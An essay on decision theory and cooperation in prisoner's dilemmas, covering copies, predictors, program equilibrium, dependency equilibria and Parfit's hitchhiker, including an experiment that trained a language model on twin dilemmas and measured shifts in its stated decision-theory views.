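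Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) defends cooperation between players who aren't copies but are both good at working out what to do. Each player wants only to maximize her own payoff. They get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player can predict the other's answer to an addition problem by doing the sum herself, and Drescher thinks she can predict the other's move in the same way. If cooperating is the correct solution, the other player will find it too, and she will get $99 rather than $1.

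The argument assumes that the players are perfectly rational and that each knows this about the other, an assumption Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. This isn't quite enough to support cooperation, because a follower of CDT also expects two rational players to make the same choice, but expects that choice to be defection. To reach Drescher's conclusion, a player must also treat the correct solution as still open and believe that her own reasoning will settle it for both of them. With an exact copy, she needn't assume that anyone is rational. As Lewis notes, two players may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

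Drescher says cooperating can cause net harm to the cooperator's interests and still be grounded in her own goals. This suggests a distinction between causal and acausal self-interest. A causally self-interested agent counts only what her act will bring about for her, while an acausally self-interested agent also counts what would be true for her if she acted that way, even if her act doesn't cause it. Neither agent gives weight to the copy's money, so sending the million is a $1,000 sacrifice by the causal standard and a $999,000 gain by the acausal one.

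A follower of CDT who cares a little about her copy may also send the million. She will do so if she values each dollar the copy receives at more than a tenth of a cent, because giving up $1,000 would get the copy $1,000,000. But she would do this even for a partner who was certain to keep his $1,000. The acausally self-interested agent wouldn't, because she would get nothing in return.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that if he wanted to build an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Schwarz and other critics, compares this to fixing a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if the question is what a selfish agent should do, since Schwarz's agent isn't selfish. However, Schwarz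 is also trying to explain why cooperative creatures might have evolved, and a change in what they care about is a good explanation of that.

### Leslie's two birds

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, John Leslie (1991) argues that an agent's connection to her copy is more than evidential. He imagines walking across a plain to what seems to be a huge mirror, but when he puts out his hand, he touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and he has met his double, who does everything he does. If he kills a bird on his side with a stone, his double's stone kills another on the far side.

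Leslie admits that he doesn't throw the second stone or cause his double to throw it. But he can make sure that his double throws it by throwing his own. He says he "quasi-causes" the second throw, meaning that if he threw, his double would too. His double also quasi-causes him to throw. Leslie thinks quasi-causing is just as good as causing for someone who wants a bird killed on the far side.

He then puts himself in a prisoner's dilemma with a computer replica, whose screen looks like a mirror. He gets 1,000 minutes of freedom if he and the replica both press CONFESS, and a million if they both press DON'T. He first tests the replica by biting his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise. When it copies even this, he thinks he should press DON'T.

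According to the dominance argument, he would gain 1,000 minutes by confessing whatever the replica did. Leslie answers by replacing the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to copy him. The actor occasionally makes a mistake, so all four outcomes are possible and the payoff table is unchanged. But pressing CONFESS would now usually cause the actor to press it too, so it would be foolish to confess on the basis of the table. Leslie concludes that the argument fails whenever the players' choices are connected, and that quasi-causation is such a connection.

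The example shows that the payoffs alone can't establish dominance. Lewis would agree, since causal dominance applies only to states that the agent can't influence. He would say that Leslie influences the actor but not the replica. To answer him, Leslie must also claim that quasi-causation is as good as causation for getting things done, which he supports mainly with stories like the one about the birds. These stories are persuasive if all that matters is whether the second bird dies, but less so to someone who thinks that a choice should depend on what the chooser does to bring that about.

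Leslie's rule is that behaviour can quasi-cause similar behaviour with a similar basis, but can't quasi-cause the basis itself. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and a disease. A smoker may quasi-cause his identical twin to smoke, because both smoke for the same reason, but he doesn't quasi-cause his twin to have the gene or develop the disease. So Leslie would eat the chocolate and still cooperate with his double. FDT recommends the same choices, though Leslie wrote 26 years before Yudkowsky and Soares.

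Lewis also applies the idea to imperfect copies. He argues that a replica that errs 8% of the time because of an unsteady power supply is no better a guide than one that errs 8% of the time because it is crude. If confessing would add one minute to a million, his formula puts the threshold at 0.5000005, so even a faint resemblance would be enough.

Leslie thinks that this can give people a reason to vote. If all his fellow Democrats were exactly like him, his voting would guarantee that they voted too. Since real Democrats are only somewhat like him, he suggests that he might quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand of them to vote. He concedes that some of the people who resemble him are Republicans, who would vote as well. The strength of this reason to vote depends on the numbers, which are guesses. A voter shares a lot with other voters, such as the weather and the news, but not much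 of the reasoning that leads her to vote or stay at home.

### Is the copy's act fixed?

Lewis argues that the agent should keep the $1,000, no matter how alike the players are or how sure they are that they will choose the same way. The copy will either send the million or not, regardless of what the agent does, so she will be $1,000 better off if she keeps the $1,000.

This reply is appealing partly because it calls the copy's act "fixed". The program and its inputs do already determine that act, but the same is true of the agent's own act. Drescher imagines an agent in a computer simulation who can step one way and reach some fruit or step the other way and fall off a cliff. The program determines which way it will step, but it should still consider what would happen in each case, because that is how it gets to the fruit. So determinism can't justify ignoring the copy, since the same reasoning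 would justify ignoring the cliff.

Lewis needs a different claim, that the copy would still do what it actually does even if she acted differently. This is odd for an exact copy, because the two start in the same state and receive the same inputs. If only she acted differently, her program would have to malfunction or the laws of nature would have to lapse in her room. A defender of CDT can accept this. To isolate what her act causes, we suppose a small departure of this kind in her room and leave the other room as it is, since nothing she does can affect it.

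This is a reasonable way to measure the effects of an act, but the agent knows that no such departure will occur. If she wants to end up with a lot of money, it isn't obvious why she should choose by comparing outcomes she knows she can't get. Lewis's complaint about the predictor in Newcomb's problem is also less natural here, because the money comes from another player doing exactly what she does, not from someone setting out to reward irrational people.

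A follower of CDT can still make Wells's point about opportunities. Anyone who sends has a partner who sends, so she was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and she took the smaller sum. Schwarz accepts that players who cooperate with their copies fare better, but he thinks the right question is what one of the players should do, and he answers that she should defect. The twin dilemma doesn't refute him, but it makes his position harder to accept, because he must advise a selfish agent to defect even though she knows that players who defect against their copies end up with $999,000 less.

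### What the agent sets when she chooses

The three theories can be consistent with all the same physical facts about the two rooms, but they differ on what varies when the agent considers her options. A causal graph makes this difference easier to see. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and colleagues compared decision theories using mechanised causal graphs, which also have a point for each variable's mechanism, the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's way of deciding.

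In the ordinary graph of the twin dilemma, one arrow runs from the agent's act to her winnings and another from the copy's act to her winnings, but no arrow connects the two acts. CDT evaluates sending by setting the agent's act to "send" and following the arrows forward. The copy's act doesn't change, so sending loses her $1,000.

The mechanised graph adds the decision procedure, with an arrow to each act. An FDT agent evaluates sending by setting the procedure, which changes both acts at once. An EDT agent instead treats her act as something she has learned. She updates her beliefs about the procedure by following the arrow backwards from her act, then updates her beliefs about the copy's act by following the other arrow forwards.

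In the graph for the chocolate example, the arrow to the migraine comes from the agent's bodily state, not her decision procedure. Setting the procedure therefore doesn't affect the migraine, so FDT agrees with CDT about the chocolate, even though it agrees with EDT about the copy.

Whether cooperating now has a causal benefit depends on what the procedure's node in the causal diagram represents. It could represent something physical, such as the program as it was when someone copied it. Its arrows would then represent ordinary causation, but the agent can't change the program as it was before the copying. Or the node could represent a mathematical function that both machines compute. A function doesn't exist at a particular time, so she wouldn't have to change the past, but it is doubtful that a function causes anything.

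A follower of CDT can therefore accept the whole graph and still deny that the agent sets the procedure by choosing, so the graph shows where CDT and FDT disagree but not which is right. A follower of FDT will answer that when an agent chooses, her procedure is producing its output, and that she controls that output as much as she controls her hand.

### A copy that has already chosen

The two agents needn't choose at the same time. Suppose someone ran the copy on Monday and the original agent chooses on Friday, without knowing what the copy did. The copy's choice now serves as a past prediction of hers, and it has already settled whether she gets the million. The payoff table is the same, and so is the rational choice on each theory.

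Leslie accepts that an agent can quasi-cause what an earlier replica has already done, and he sees no conflict between this and the replica's choice having been caused by its own previous states. Drescher gives a simpler example. He asks whether the state of a deterministic universe a billion years ago was one that leads, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being raised now. If he wants the answer to be yes, he only has to raise it. This doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he thinks he has as much choice about the answer as he has about raising his hand.

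In practice, moving the copy into the past may weaken the match. An agent who knows that her copy has already chosen has information that the copy lacked. This could affect her choice in a way that a difference in hat colour probably would not, since many people lose interest in cooperating once they think the other person's choice is settled. She then has to ask how strongly her act still indicates what the copy did, under EDT, or whether the procedure's response to her situation is tied to its response to the copy's, under FDT.

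### The son who decides as his father did

The agent in these examples doesn't know what her copy did, but Schwarz's objection to FDT concerns an agent who does. A man is wondering whether to have children and is sure they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist.

Schwarz takes FDT to evaluate an act by what would be the case if FDT recommended it. If FDT recommended not having children, the man's father would probably not have had any, and the man wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, even though this will make him miserable. A follower of CDT in the same position would have no children and a much better life.

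*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a life without children at $1,000,000, a life with children at $100,000, and not existing at $0. Suppose the man has a 0.99 chance of existing if the procedure favours having children and a 0.01 chance if it doesn't.

| | Have children | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| FDT | $99,000 | $10,000 |

EDT agrees with CDT, because the man already knows that he exists, and deciding against children would give him no reason to doubt it. Having children has a value of minus $900,000 under both theories, and comes out ahead only under FDT, by $89,000. The case differs from the twin dilemma in more than the copy being in the past. An agent who doesn't know what her copy did can expect to be richer if she cooperates, but the man already has everything his father's choice could give him, so he can't expect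 his sacrifice to make him better off.

Some of Schwarz's readers replied that the case is impossible. If the father also expected to be miserable, he would have had children only because his own existence depended on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor would have had no such reason and so would have stayed childless. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This seems right, since an agent can believe something about his family history that couldn't be true of every generation.

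The best reply is that Schwarz compares the theories unfairly. In his story, the father follows FDT, so the son's existence depends on his own procedure if he follows FDT but not if he follows CDT. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* points out that the unfairness could go the other way. If the father followed CDT, a son who followed FDT would be free to remain childless. In the fair version, which the paper calls Procreation*, the father follows the same procedure as the son. Sons who follow FDT then exist but are miserable, while sons who follow CDT almost certainly don't exist.

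This answers Schwarz's claim that followers of FDT do worse, but it doesn't show that the son's sacrifice is good for him. With the same numbers, about 99 of 100 possible sons who follow FDT exist, with $100,000 each, and about one of 100 who follow CDT exists, with $1,000,000. If the sons who never exist count as people who got nothing, the average is $99,000 for FDT and $10,000 for CDT. Among the sons who exist, a follower of CDT has ten times as much money as a follower of FDT.

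A commenter on the reply similarly objected that the man already exists, and that FDT wins only if he cares about how many possible histories include him. The answer was that since he exists and decides as his father did, he will have children. But this is a prediction about what he will do, and it doesn't give him a reason to do it.

If self-interest means caring about how one's own life goes, the son's sacrifice doesn't serve it. He already exists, and having children makes his life worse. The sacrifice would make sense for someone choosing a procedure before it was settled whether he would exist, if such a person could have interests. According to FDT, the son should choose as though he were still in that position.

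Schwarz suggests a more modest supposition, in which an agent asks what would be true if she were the kind of person who chose this act, without supposing anything about FDT in general. The son's father would then be irrelevant unless he shares the son's dispositions. The agent would also avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians derive whatever follows from a false assumption, including an explicit contradiction. Schwarz worries that a follower of FDT who supposes a falsehood could likewise conclude that the box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. FDT still lacks an account of such suppositions that allows the conclusion "my copy would send too" but blocks these others.

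### Training a language model on twin dilemmas

Copies of one language model are about the closest thing to exact copies that can currently be put in a prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment published in August 2026, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on dilemmas of this kind to see whether the training would also change its answers to questions about decision theory.

In one of the 32 scenarios, two vendors decide separately whether to hold or slash their prices. According to the prompt, the other vendor is the same model reading the same sheet. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1, so cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two.

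The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has scored well. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each scenario. The researchers scored each attempt by the average points it would have earned against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

This method favours defection. Suppose that 10 of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator meets 9 other cooperators and scores 2 × 9/15 − 1 = 0.2. A defector meets 10 and scores 2 × 10/15, or about 1.33. In any mixed group, defectors score about 1.13 points more than cooperators, so the training strengthens defection. If all 16 cooperate, they each score 1 point, so no attempt is above average and the training reinforces nothing.

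A model's output is partly random, so two attempts by the same model are not quite like an original and its exact copy. This affects what EDT recommends. Suppose the model has a fixed but unknown chance of cooperating. Cooperating is then evidence that the chance is high, and therefore that the other attempt will cooperate too. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the model's credence that the other attempt cooperates is more than 0.5 higher given that it cooperates than given that it defects. If the only possible chances are 0 and 1, the difference is 1 and EDT recommends cooperating. If every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the difference is only 1/3 and EDT recommends defecting. It also recommends defecting if the chance is known exactly, because the difference is then 0.

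After 70 training steps, the researchers asked the model which decision theory was correct. Across 1,000 samples, it answered CDT 3.4 times as often as the original model. Most of the original model's other answers had favoured FDT and related theories rather than EDT. The researchers also asked each version 20 times whether cooperating in a twin dilemma was irrational. The trained model answered yes 18 times, up from zero before training.

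The researchers also ran a broader test using DTBench, a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, and scores each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After the training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT only. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT now agreed only with CDT.

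The shift on the benchmark matters most, because those questions go beyond the scenarios that the model trained on. But the researchers tested only one model, in a very simple setting that they designed to produce the effect with few resources. They don't expect companies to train models on dilemmas so similar to this one. In more varied training, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, and other training might easily reverse it.

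The experiment also does not favour CDT as a theory of what a selfish agent should do. The scoring compared each attempt with 15 others whose choices were already settled, which is the comparison used in CDT. If the researchers had compared whole groups, a group of cooperators would have averaged 1 point per attempt and a group of defectors 0.

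## The prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who predicts you

An exact copy always does what the agent does, but most opponents are strangers with only a rough idea of what she will do. In *three reasons to cooperate*, Paul Christiano imagines two civilizations that see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a single game, in which each player either cooperates and takes on a 1% risk of dying, or defects, which avoids that risk but gives the other player a 2% risk.

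| The agent's risk of death | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1% | 3% |
| She defects | 0% | 2% |

The 3% is the sum of the two risks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and defecting lowers a player's risk by one percentage point whatever the other player does.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Christiano gives three reasons why she might cooperate anyway, and measures each with a number.

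K is how much she values the other player's survival, as a fraction of how much she values her own. Cooperating raises her risk of dying by one percentage point and lowers the other player's by two, which she values as much as lowering her own by 2K points. If K is above 0.5, her concern for the other player is reason enough to cooperate.

C measures the correlation between the two decisions. It is the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, minus the probability that he cooperates given that she defects, counting only the part of this difference that comes from their deciding in similar ways. Both are people taken from ordinary life to decide how nice to be to an alien, and they may think about it alike. His cooperation lowers her risk by two points, so the correlation is worth 2C to her under EDT.

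R is a difference of the same kind, but it comes from his prediction of her. If he cooperates only with people he expects to cooperate, her cooperating is evidence that he expected it and so cooperated too. Christiano compares this to trade, where a seller offers a toaster to anyone who gives her $1 because she thinks people will pay if she has that policy and won't if she doesn't. In the wormhole game, each player has to rely on a prediction because he can't see whether the other has paid.

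Together the three reasons are worth 2K + 2C + 2R, and cooperating costs 1, so Christiano concludes that she should cooperate if

K + C + R > 0.5

This is slightly too lenient. When the other player cooperates, he takes on a 1% risk himself, and she minds this if she cares about him. His cooperation is therefore worth 2 − K to her, not 2. The full comparison is 2K − 1 + (2 − K)(C + R) > 0, and dividing by 2 gives

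K + (C + R)(1 − K/2) > 0.5

If K is 0.2 and C + R is 0.32, she should cooperate according to the simple sum, which is 0.52, but defect according to the exact one, which is 0.488. The simple rule understates the C + R she needs, but always by less than 0.04, and the error disappears when K is zero.

For a self-interested agent, K is zero. Under CDT, C and R don't count, because her choice affects neither how the other player thinks nor what he has predicted. The causal benefit of cooperating is 2K − 1 points, which for her is −1. Christiano allows an exception if the other player predicts by running a simulation that she might be in. Under EDT, the evidential benefit of cooperating is 2(C + R) − 1 points for her, so she may have good reason to cooperate with a stranger whose survival she doesn't care about.

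FDT also allows a self-interested agent to cooperate, but it counts C only to the extent that the two players run the same procedure, and R only to the extent that his prediction models her procedure. One commenter on Christiano's post expected this kind of link to be weak in practice because it seems to break easily.

### How good the prediction has to be

Christiano thinks C is very hard to estimate. It is probably above zero, but it could be tiny, especially if the agent has already watched other people play. She then has a fair idea of what people do in this game, so she learns little more about a stranger from her own choice.

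R depends on how well the other player predicts her and on whether he repays cooperation. If he always cooperates when he expects her to and defects when he doesn't, and his reliability p is the same for cooperators and defectors, then R = 2p − 1. A self-interested follower of EDT with no other reason to cooperate needs R above 0.5, and so p above 0.75. Lewis's formula from the twin dilemma gives the same threshold, since she gives up half of what she stands to gain. If she is unsure whether he repays cooperation, R shrinks in proportion to her confidence that he does. With p at 0.9, she has to be more than 62.5% confident.

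Another commenter thought people could already predict each other this well. He said he could usually tell which of his friends would cooperate, partly because they describe honestly how they would decide. Christiano replied that what matters is how much the opponent's forecast differs between when she cooperates and when she defects. An old friend may be right about her 95% of the time because she nearly always cooperates. If she defected today, he would probably still have expected her to cooperate, so R is close to zero despite his accuracy.

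Another objection was that R is only a kind of C. People may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, and everyone's habits of dealing with others include rough forecasts of how others behave, so it is unclear where similarity stops and prediction starts. Christiano agreed that "correlation" was a confusing name for C and said he should have called it similarity, but he maintained that neither R nor C is a subset of the other. Two players can make the same choice because similar processes produced them, or because one forecasts the other and acts on the forecast.

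Under EDT, only the sum of C and R affects the agent's choice. The distinction between them still matters to anyone who wants to make cooperation more likely, because letting the other player observe the agent better raises R without changing C. R can also be high between players who think nothing alike, but only if the predictor wants to repay cooperation.

### Why a large universe moves some people and not others

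Suppose people play the wormhole game all over a very large universe. If the agent cooperates, she should expect slightly more cooperation everywhere, because many of the other players reason a little like her. Christiano averages C and K over all the players, counting the agent herself as a player for whom both are 1. Leaving R aside, she should cooperate if

2 × (average C) × (average K) > average of (C × K)

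The left side measures the risk that the extra cooperators spare their opponents. The right side measures the risk that they take on themselves.

Suppose C and K are both 0.001 for every stranger. In a single game, K + C is 0.002, far below 0.5. But each distant player adds a net gain of 1% × 0.001 × 0.001, which is a millionth of the 1% risk she takes on herself. With more than about a million players, the combined distant gains outweigh her own risk, and with a billion they are about a thousand times as large.

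For a self-interested agent, K is 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. With N players, K and C × K both average 1/N, so N cancels and the condition becomes average C > 0.5. The condition again depends on whether her own opponent is likely enough to do as she does. Christiano says in the comments that the size of the universe isn't relevant to someone who cares only about what happens to her. He also expects the argument to be weak for people who care mostly about observers very like themselves, because the people they care about are the ones most likely to take on the extra risk with them.

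This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as trade between agents with different values in universes that can't affect each other. An agent's payoff is the sum of what she achieves for her values in her own universe and what all the other agents achieve for them elsewhere. With very many agents, her own contribution is negligible.

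The gains depend on how common the other values are. Suppose there are two sets of values, and the good an agent does for either set grows with the square root of what she spends on it. If half of all agents hold each set and everyone splits her resources equally, agents do about 41% more good for each set than if everyone had served only her own. If each agent instead thinks that only a quarter of the others hold the opposite values, the best deal that treats both sides alike yields a gain of about 5%.

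A self-interested agent gets nothing from such a deal, because nobody in another universe can do anything for her. In Treutlein's formula, her term for the other agents is zero, however many there are. But an agent doesn't have to be selfless to have a reason to join. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has one, provided that it also wants paperclips far away.

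Caring about others can also make up for poor prediction. Suppose 1,000 people who tend to overthink things each face a similar opponent, and the agent's opponent can tell only that the agent is one of them. If one more of the 1,000 cooperates, well-informed opponents should each be 0.1 percentage points more confident that the person they face will cooperate. If each opponent becomes that much more likely to cooperate in return, the 1,000 people together avoid 2 percentage points of risk, while the agent has taken on 1. An agent who cares equally about all 1,000 should therefore cooperate, but a self-interested agent should defect because it receives only 0.002 points of the benefit. Christiano concludes that selfish agents probably need opponents who can simulate them in more detail. He thinks the riskiest step in his argument is treating a poor predictor as someone with accurate beliefs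 about a group.

### Programs that read each other's code

An opponent who can read the agent's source code has a much better basis for prediction. If each outcome in Christiano's game scores 3 minus the player's risk in percentage points, the result is the table that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses for games between programs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
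|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| She defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Her payoff comes first in each cell. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, meaning that this is the only combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only her own.

Now suppose each player submits a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against this program, a player gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting any other, so two copies of it form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate.

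A stray comment in the code is enough to make these programs defect. In an interview that Filan (2026) published as *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that two people working independently might write programs that differ by a single space. He also recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. He remembers that the winner contained those words but defected.

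Critch's FairBot predicts what its opponent will do instead of checking whether the opponent is like itself. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since the proof is very short, and defects against one that always defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to need the other to cooperate first, which suggests that both will reach the limit k and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

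The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of p, then p is true" can also prove p. Let p be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. It follows from their code that if there is a short enough proof of p, both will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of p.

The argument starts by constructing a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then p". Suppose S has a proof. The system can also prove that S has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of p. The FairBots would find that proof and cooperate, so p would be true. This shows that if S has a proof, then p. That is what S states, so the argument has proved S, and p follows. Critch's version keeps track of how long the proofs are, so it applies to real programs that must stop searching at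 some point.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proofs are sound. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 from it, and gets 2 by submitting another FairBot, so two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Small differences in their code don't prevent cooperation. Critch proves that, with large enough limits on the proof search, any two programs cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. Oesterheld notes that this kind of robustness is still an intuitive idea that game theorists have not yet built into a definition of equilibrium.

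A self-interested player can sometimes do better than FairBot, though. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2, while defecting would get 3. That program's move doesn't depend on its opponent's, so C and R are both zero, and a self-interested agent should defect under all three theories.

### Critch's challenge to causal decision theory

Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms, which print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so from a purely causal standpoint each would do better to print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that this outcome can't occur. A FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. He adds that each program benefits from its own cooperation because its opponent reads its code, and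 does so before the program has worked out its answer.

Someone choosing which program to submit can follow CDT without difficulty. Her code affects what the opponent proves, so against a FairBot she gets 2 by submitting another FairBot and 1 by submitting a program that always defects. The conflict arises only if the program itself uses CDT to choose its answer just before printing it. Such a program would defect, its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates, and each would get 1.

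A follower of CDT can accept all this and still say that the program's code, not its final act, got the opponent to cooperate. FairBot doesn't weigh consequences, so its success doesn't show that cooperating was the rational choice when it produced its output. Critch's example is better evidence against designing programs that others can read and that apply CDT afresh when they act. FDT doesn't separate designing from acting in this way, because the opponent's proof is about the procedure whose output the agent is choosing.

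### Spohn's dependency equilibria

The Nash equilibrium assumes that one player's choice would stay the same if the other's changed. Wolfgang Spohn drops this assumption in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*. A dependency equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the possible pairs of acts, which may be correlated. Each act a player might choose with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff of all her acts, with each act's payoff calculated conditional on her doing it, so in effect both players follow EDT.

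In the table above, let a be the probability that the other player cooperates given that she does, and b the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is worth 2a, and defecting is worth 3b + 1 × (1 − b) = 1 + 2b. If she might do either, these values must be equal, so a − b = 0.5, which is where Christiano's self-interested agent is indifferent. For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.125. Then a is 0.75, b is 0.25, and each act is worth 1.5.

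If both players are certain to cooperate, b is undefined, because it is conditional on defection, which has probability zero. Spohn therefore treats certain cooperation as the limit of a series of cases in which every outcome has a nonzero probability. Suppose that joint defection has a small probability e, and that each mismatch has the much smaller probability e². As e shrinks, a approaches 1 and b approaches 0, so cooperating is worth nearly 2 and defecting nearly 1. Joint cooperation therefore counts as a dependency equilibrium.

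Joint defection counts as well, since Spohn's definition includes every Nash equilibrium. (*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition that excludes some of them.) Treutlein, who considers the concept well suited to cooperation across universes, extends one of Spohn's results to show that an outcome qualifies if it is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium. So the concept allows cooperation but doesn't require it. To conclude that rational players will cooperate, Spohn has to add the assumption that they will settle on the equilibrium that is best for them both.

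Spohn raises the most obvious objection himself. If Bob sees what Ann does before choosing, his act depends on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium, her act must also depend on his, which seems to require a causal loop. Spohn says he dismissed these equilibria as nonsense for this reason when he first thought of them in 1982.

Spohn answers by separating deciding from acting. Neither player's act influences the other's, but each player reaches a decision over a period of time, during which the two can influence each other. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the agent can regard herself as having decided long ago to take one box, so that her decision came before the prediction and helped to cause it. Spohn had defended two-boxing for more than twenty years, but this account lets him recommend taking one box without giving up causal reasoning.

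The answer works if there is some channel between the two decisions, but prisoners in separate cells don't have one. Spohn says they should still see their decisions as entangled, because only then can each maximize expected payoff. But being profitable to act on doesn't make a belief reasonable, and Spohn admits he remains uncertain about this part of his account.

A follower of EDT doesn't need the loop, because a common cause, such as similar training, can make each act evidence of the other. But she needs evidence that the correlation is at least 0.5. Spohn's definition takes the correlation as given, and two strangers may have little reason to believe it exists.

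### Fourny's perfect prediction

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) assumes that both players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been true if either had chosen differently. He eliminates every outcome inconsistent with these assumptions and calls what remains, if anything, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

In the same table, a player who defects is sure of at least 1, so she would never knowingly cooperate for a payoff of 0. This rules out both outcomes in which only one player cooperates. A player who cooperates is then sure of 2, so it would be irrational to defect knowing that each player will get 1. This rules out joint defection and leaves only joint cooperation. Fourny also checks that joint cooperation is stable. If one player had defected, the other would have foreseen it and would not have cooperated for a payoff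 of 0, so the defector would have got 1 instead of 2.

Unlike Hofstadter's superrationality, the procedure doesn't require the players to be in symmetrical positions. In one of Fourny's larger games, the Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, while his procedure leads to an outcome that gives them 6 and 8. When Fourny's equilibrium exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In some games the procedure eliminates every outcome, so there is no equilibrium. It also requires that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

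Fourny distinguishes his approach from both CDT and EDT. Like CDT, it considers what would happen if the agent acted differently, but it lets the prediction vary with the act. He thinks that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem leaves open whether the predictor would still have been right if the agent had chosen otherwise, and that CDT and his own theory rest on different assumptions about this. FDT also lets the prediction vary, but only where the predictor has modelled the agent's procedure. Fourny assumes that the prediction would have been correct however the predictor made it.

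The worry about loops applies here too. Fourny says that when players move one after another, the prediction must cause the solution it predicts, although the prediction also depends on what the players would do. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, he replies that one thing can depend on another without being its effect. His example is a pair of entangled particles. If one particle's measurement had come out differently, the other's would have too, though neither influences the other. This may show that such dependence is possible, but it doesn't show that an agent can use it to get what she wants, because a physicist can't choose how her measurement comes out.

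The eliminations involve no loop in time. They test whether an outcome could still happen if the players foresaw it, and only joint cooperation passes. The test is of little use to players who predict each other imperfectly, whereas Christiano's condition still gives an answer when the other player is right only 70% of the time. Fourny points out that the players need only believe that they are transparent, and he suggests this as a model of honest people who feel that everyone can see through them. A self-interested person who holds this belief falsely still gives up a point by cooperating and gets nothing in return.

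## Paying a rescuer once the rescue is over

Parfit imagines a man who is transparent because he blushes when he lies. The man also never does what he believes will be worse for himself. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The stranger can tell that he is lying and drives on, leaving him in the desert for the night.

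Deciding in the desert to pay would help the stranded man, because the stranger would then believe him. Parfit replies that the man can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. To decide sincerely, he would have to believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. He would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

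Parfit gives no figures. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller will die if the driver leaves her, which for her is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He can't enforce the agreement, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that he is right about 99% of the people who would pay and 99% of those who wouldn't. By the time she reaches the cash machine, he has already made his prediction.

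### What the driver gains

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes both people selfish. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions. He will take the traveller to town if it is in his own interest, and he doesn't want to have to sue her in small claims court. His motives are easy to understand, unlike those of a predictor who gives away a million dollars for no stated reason.

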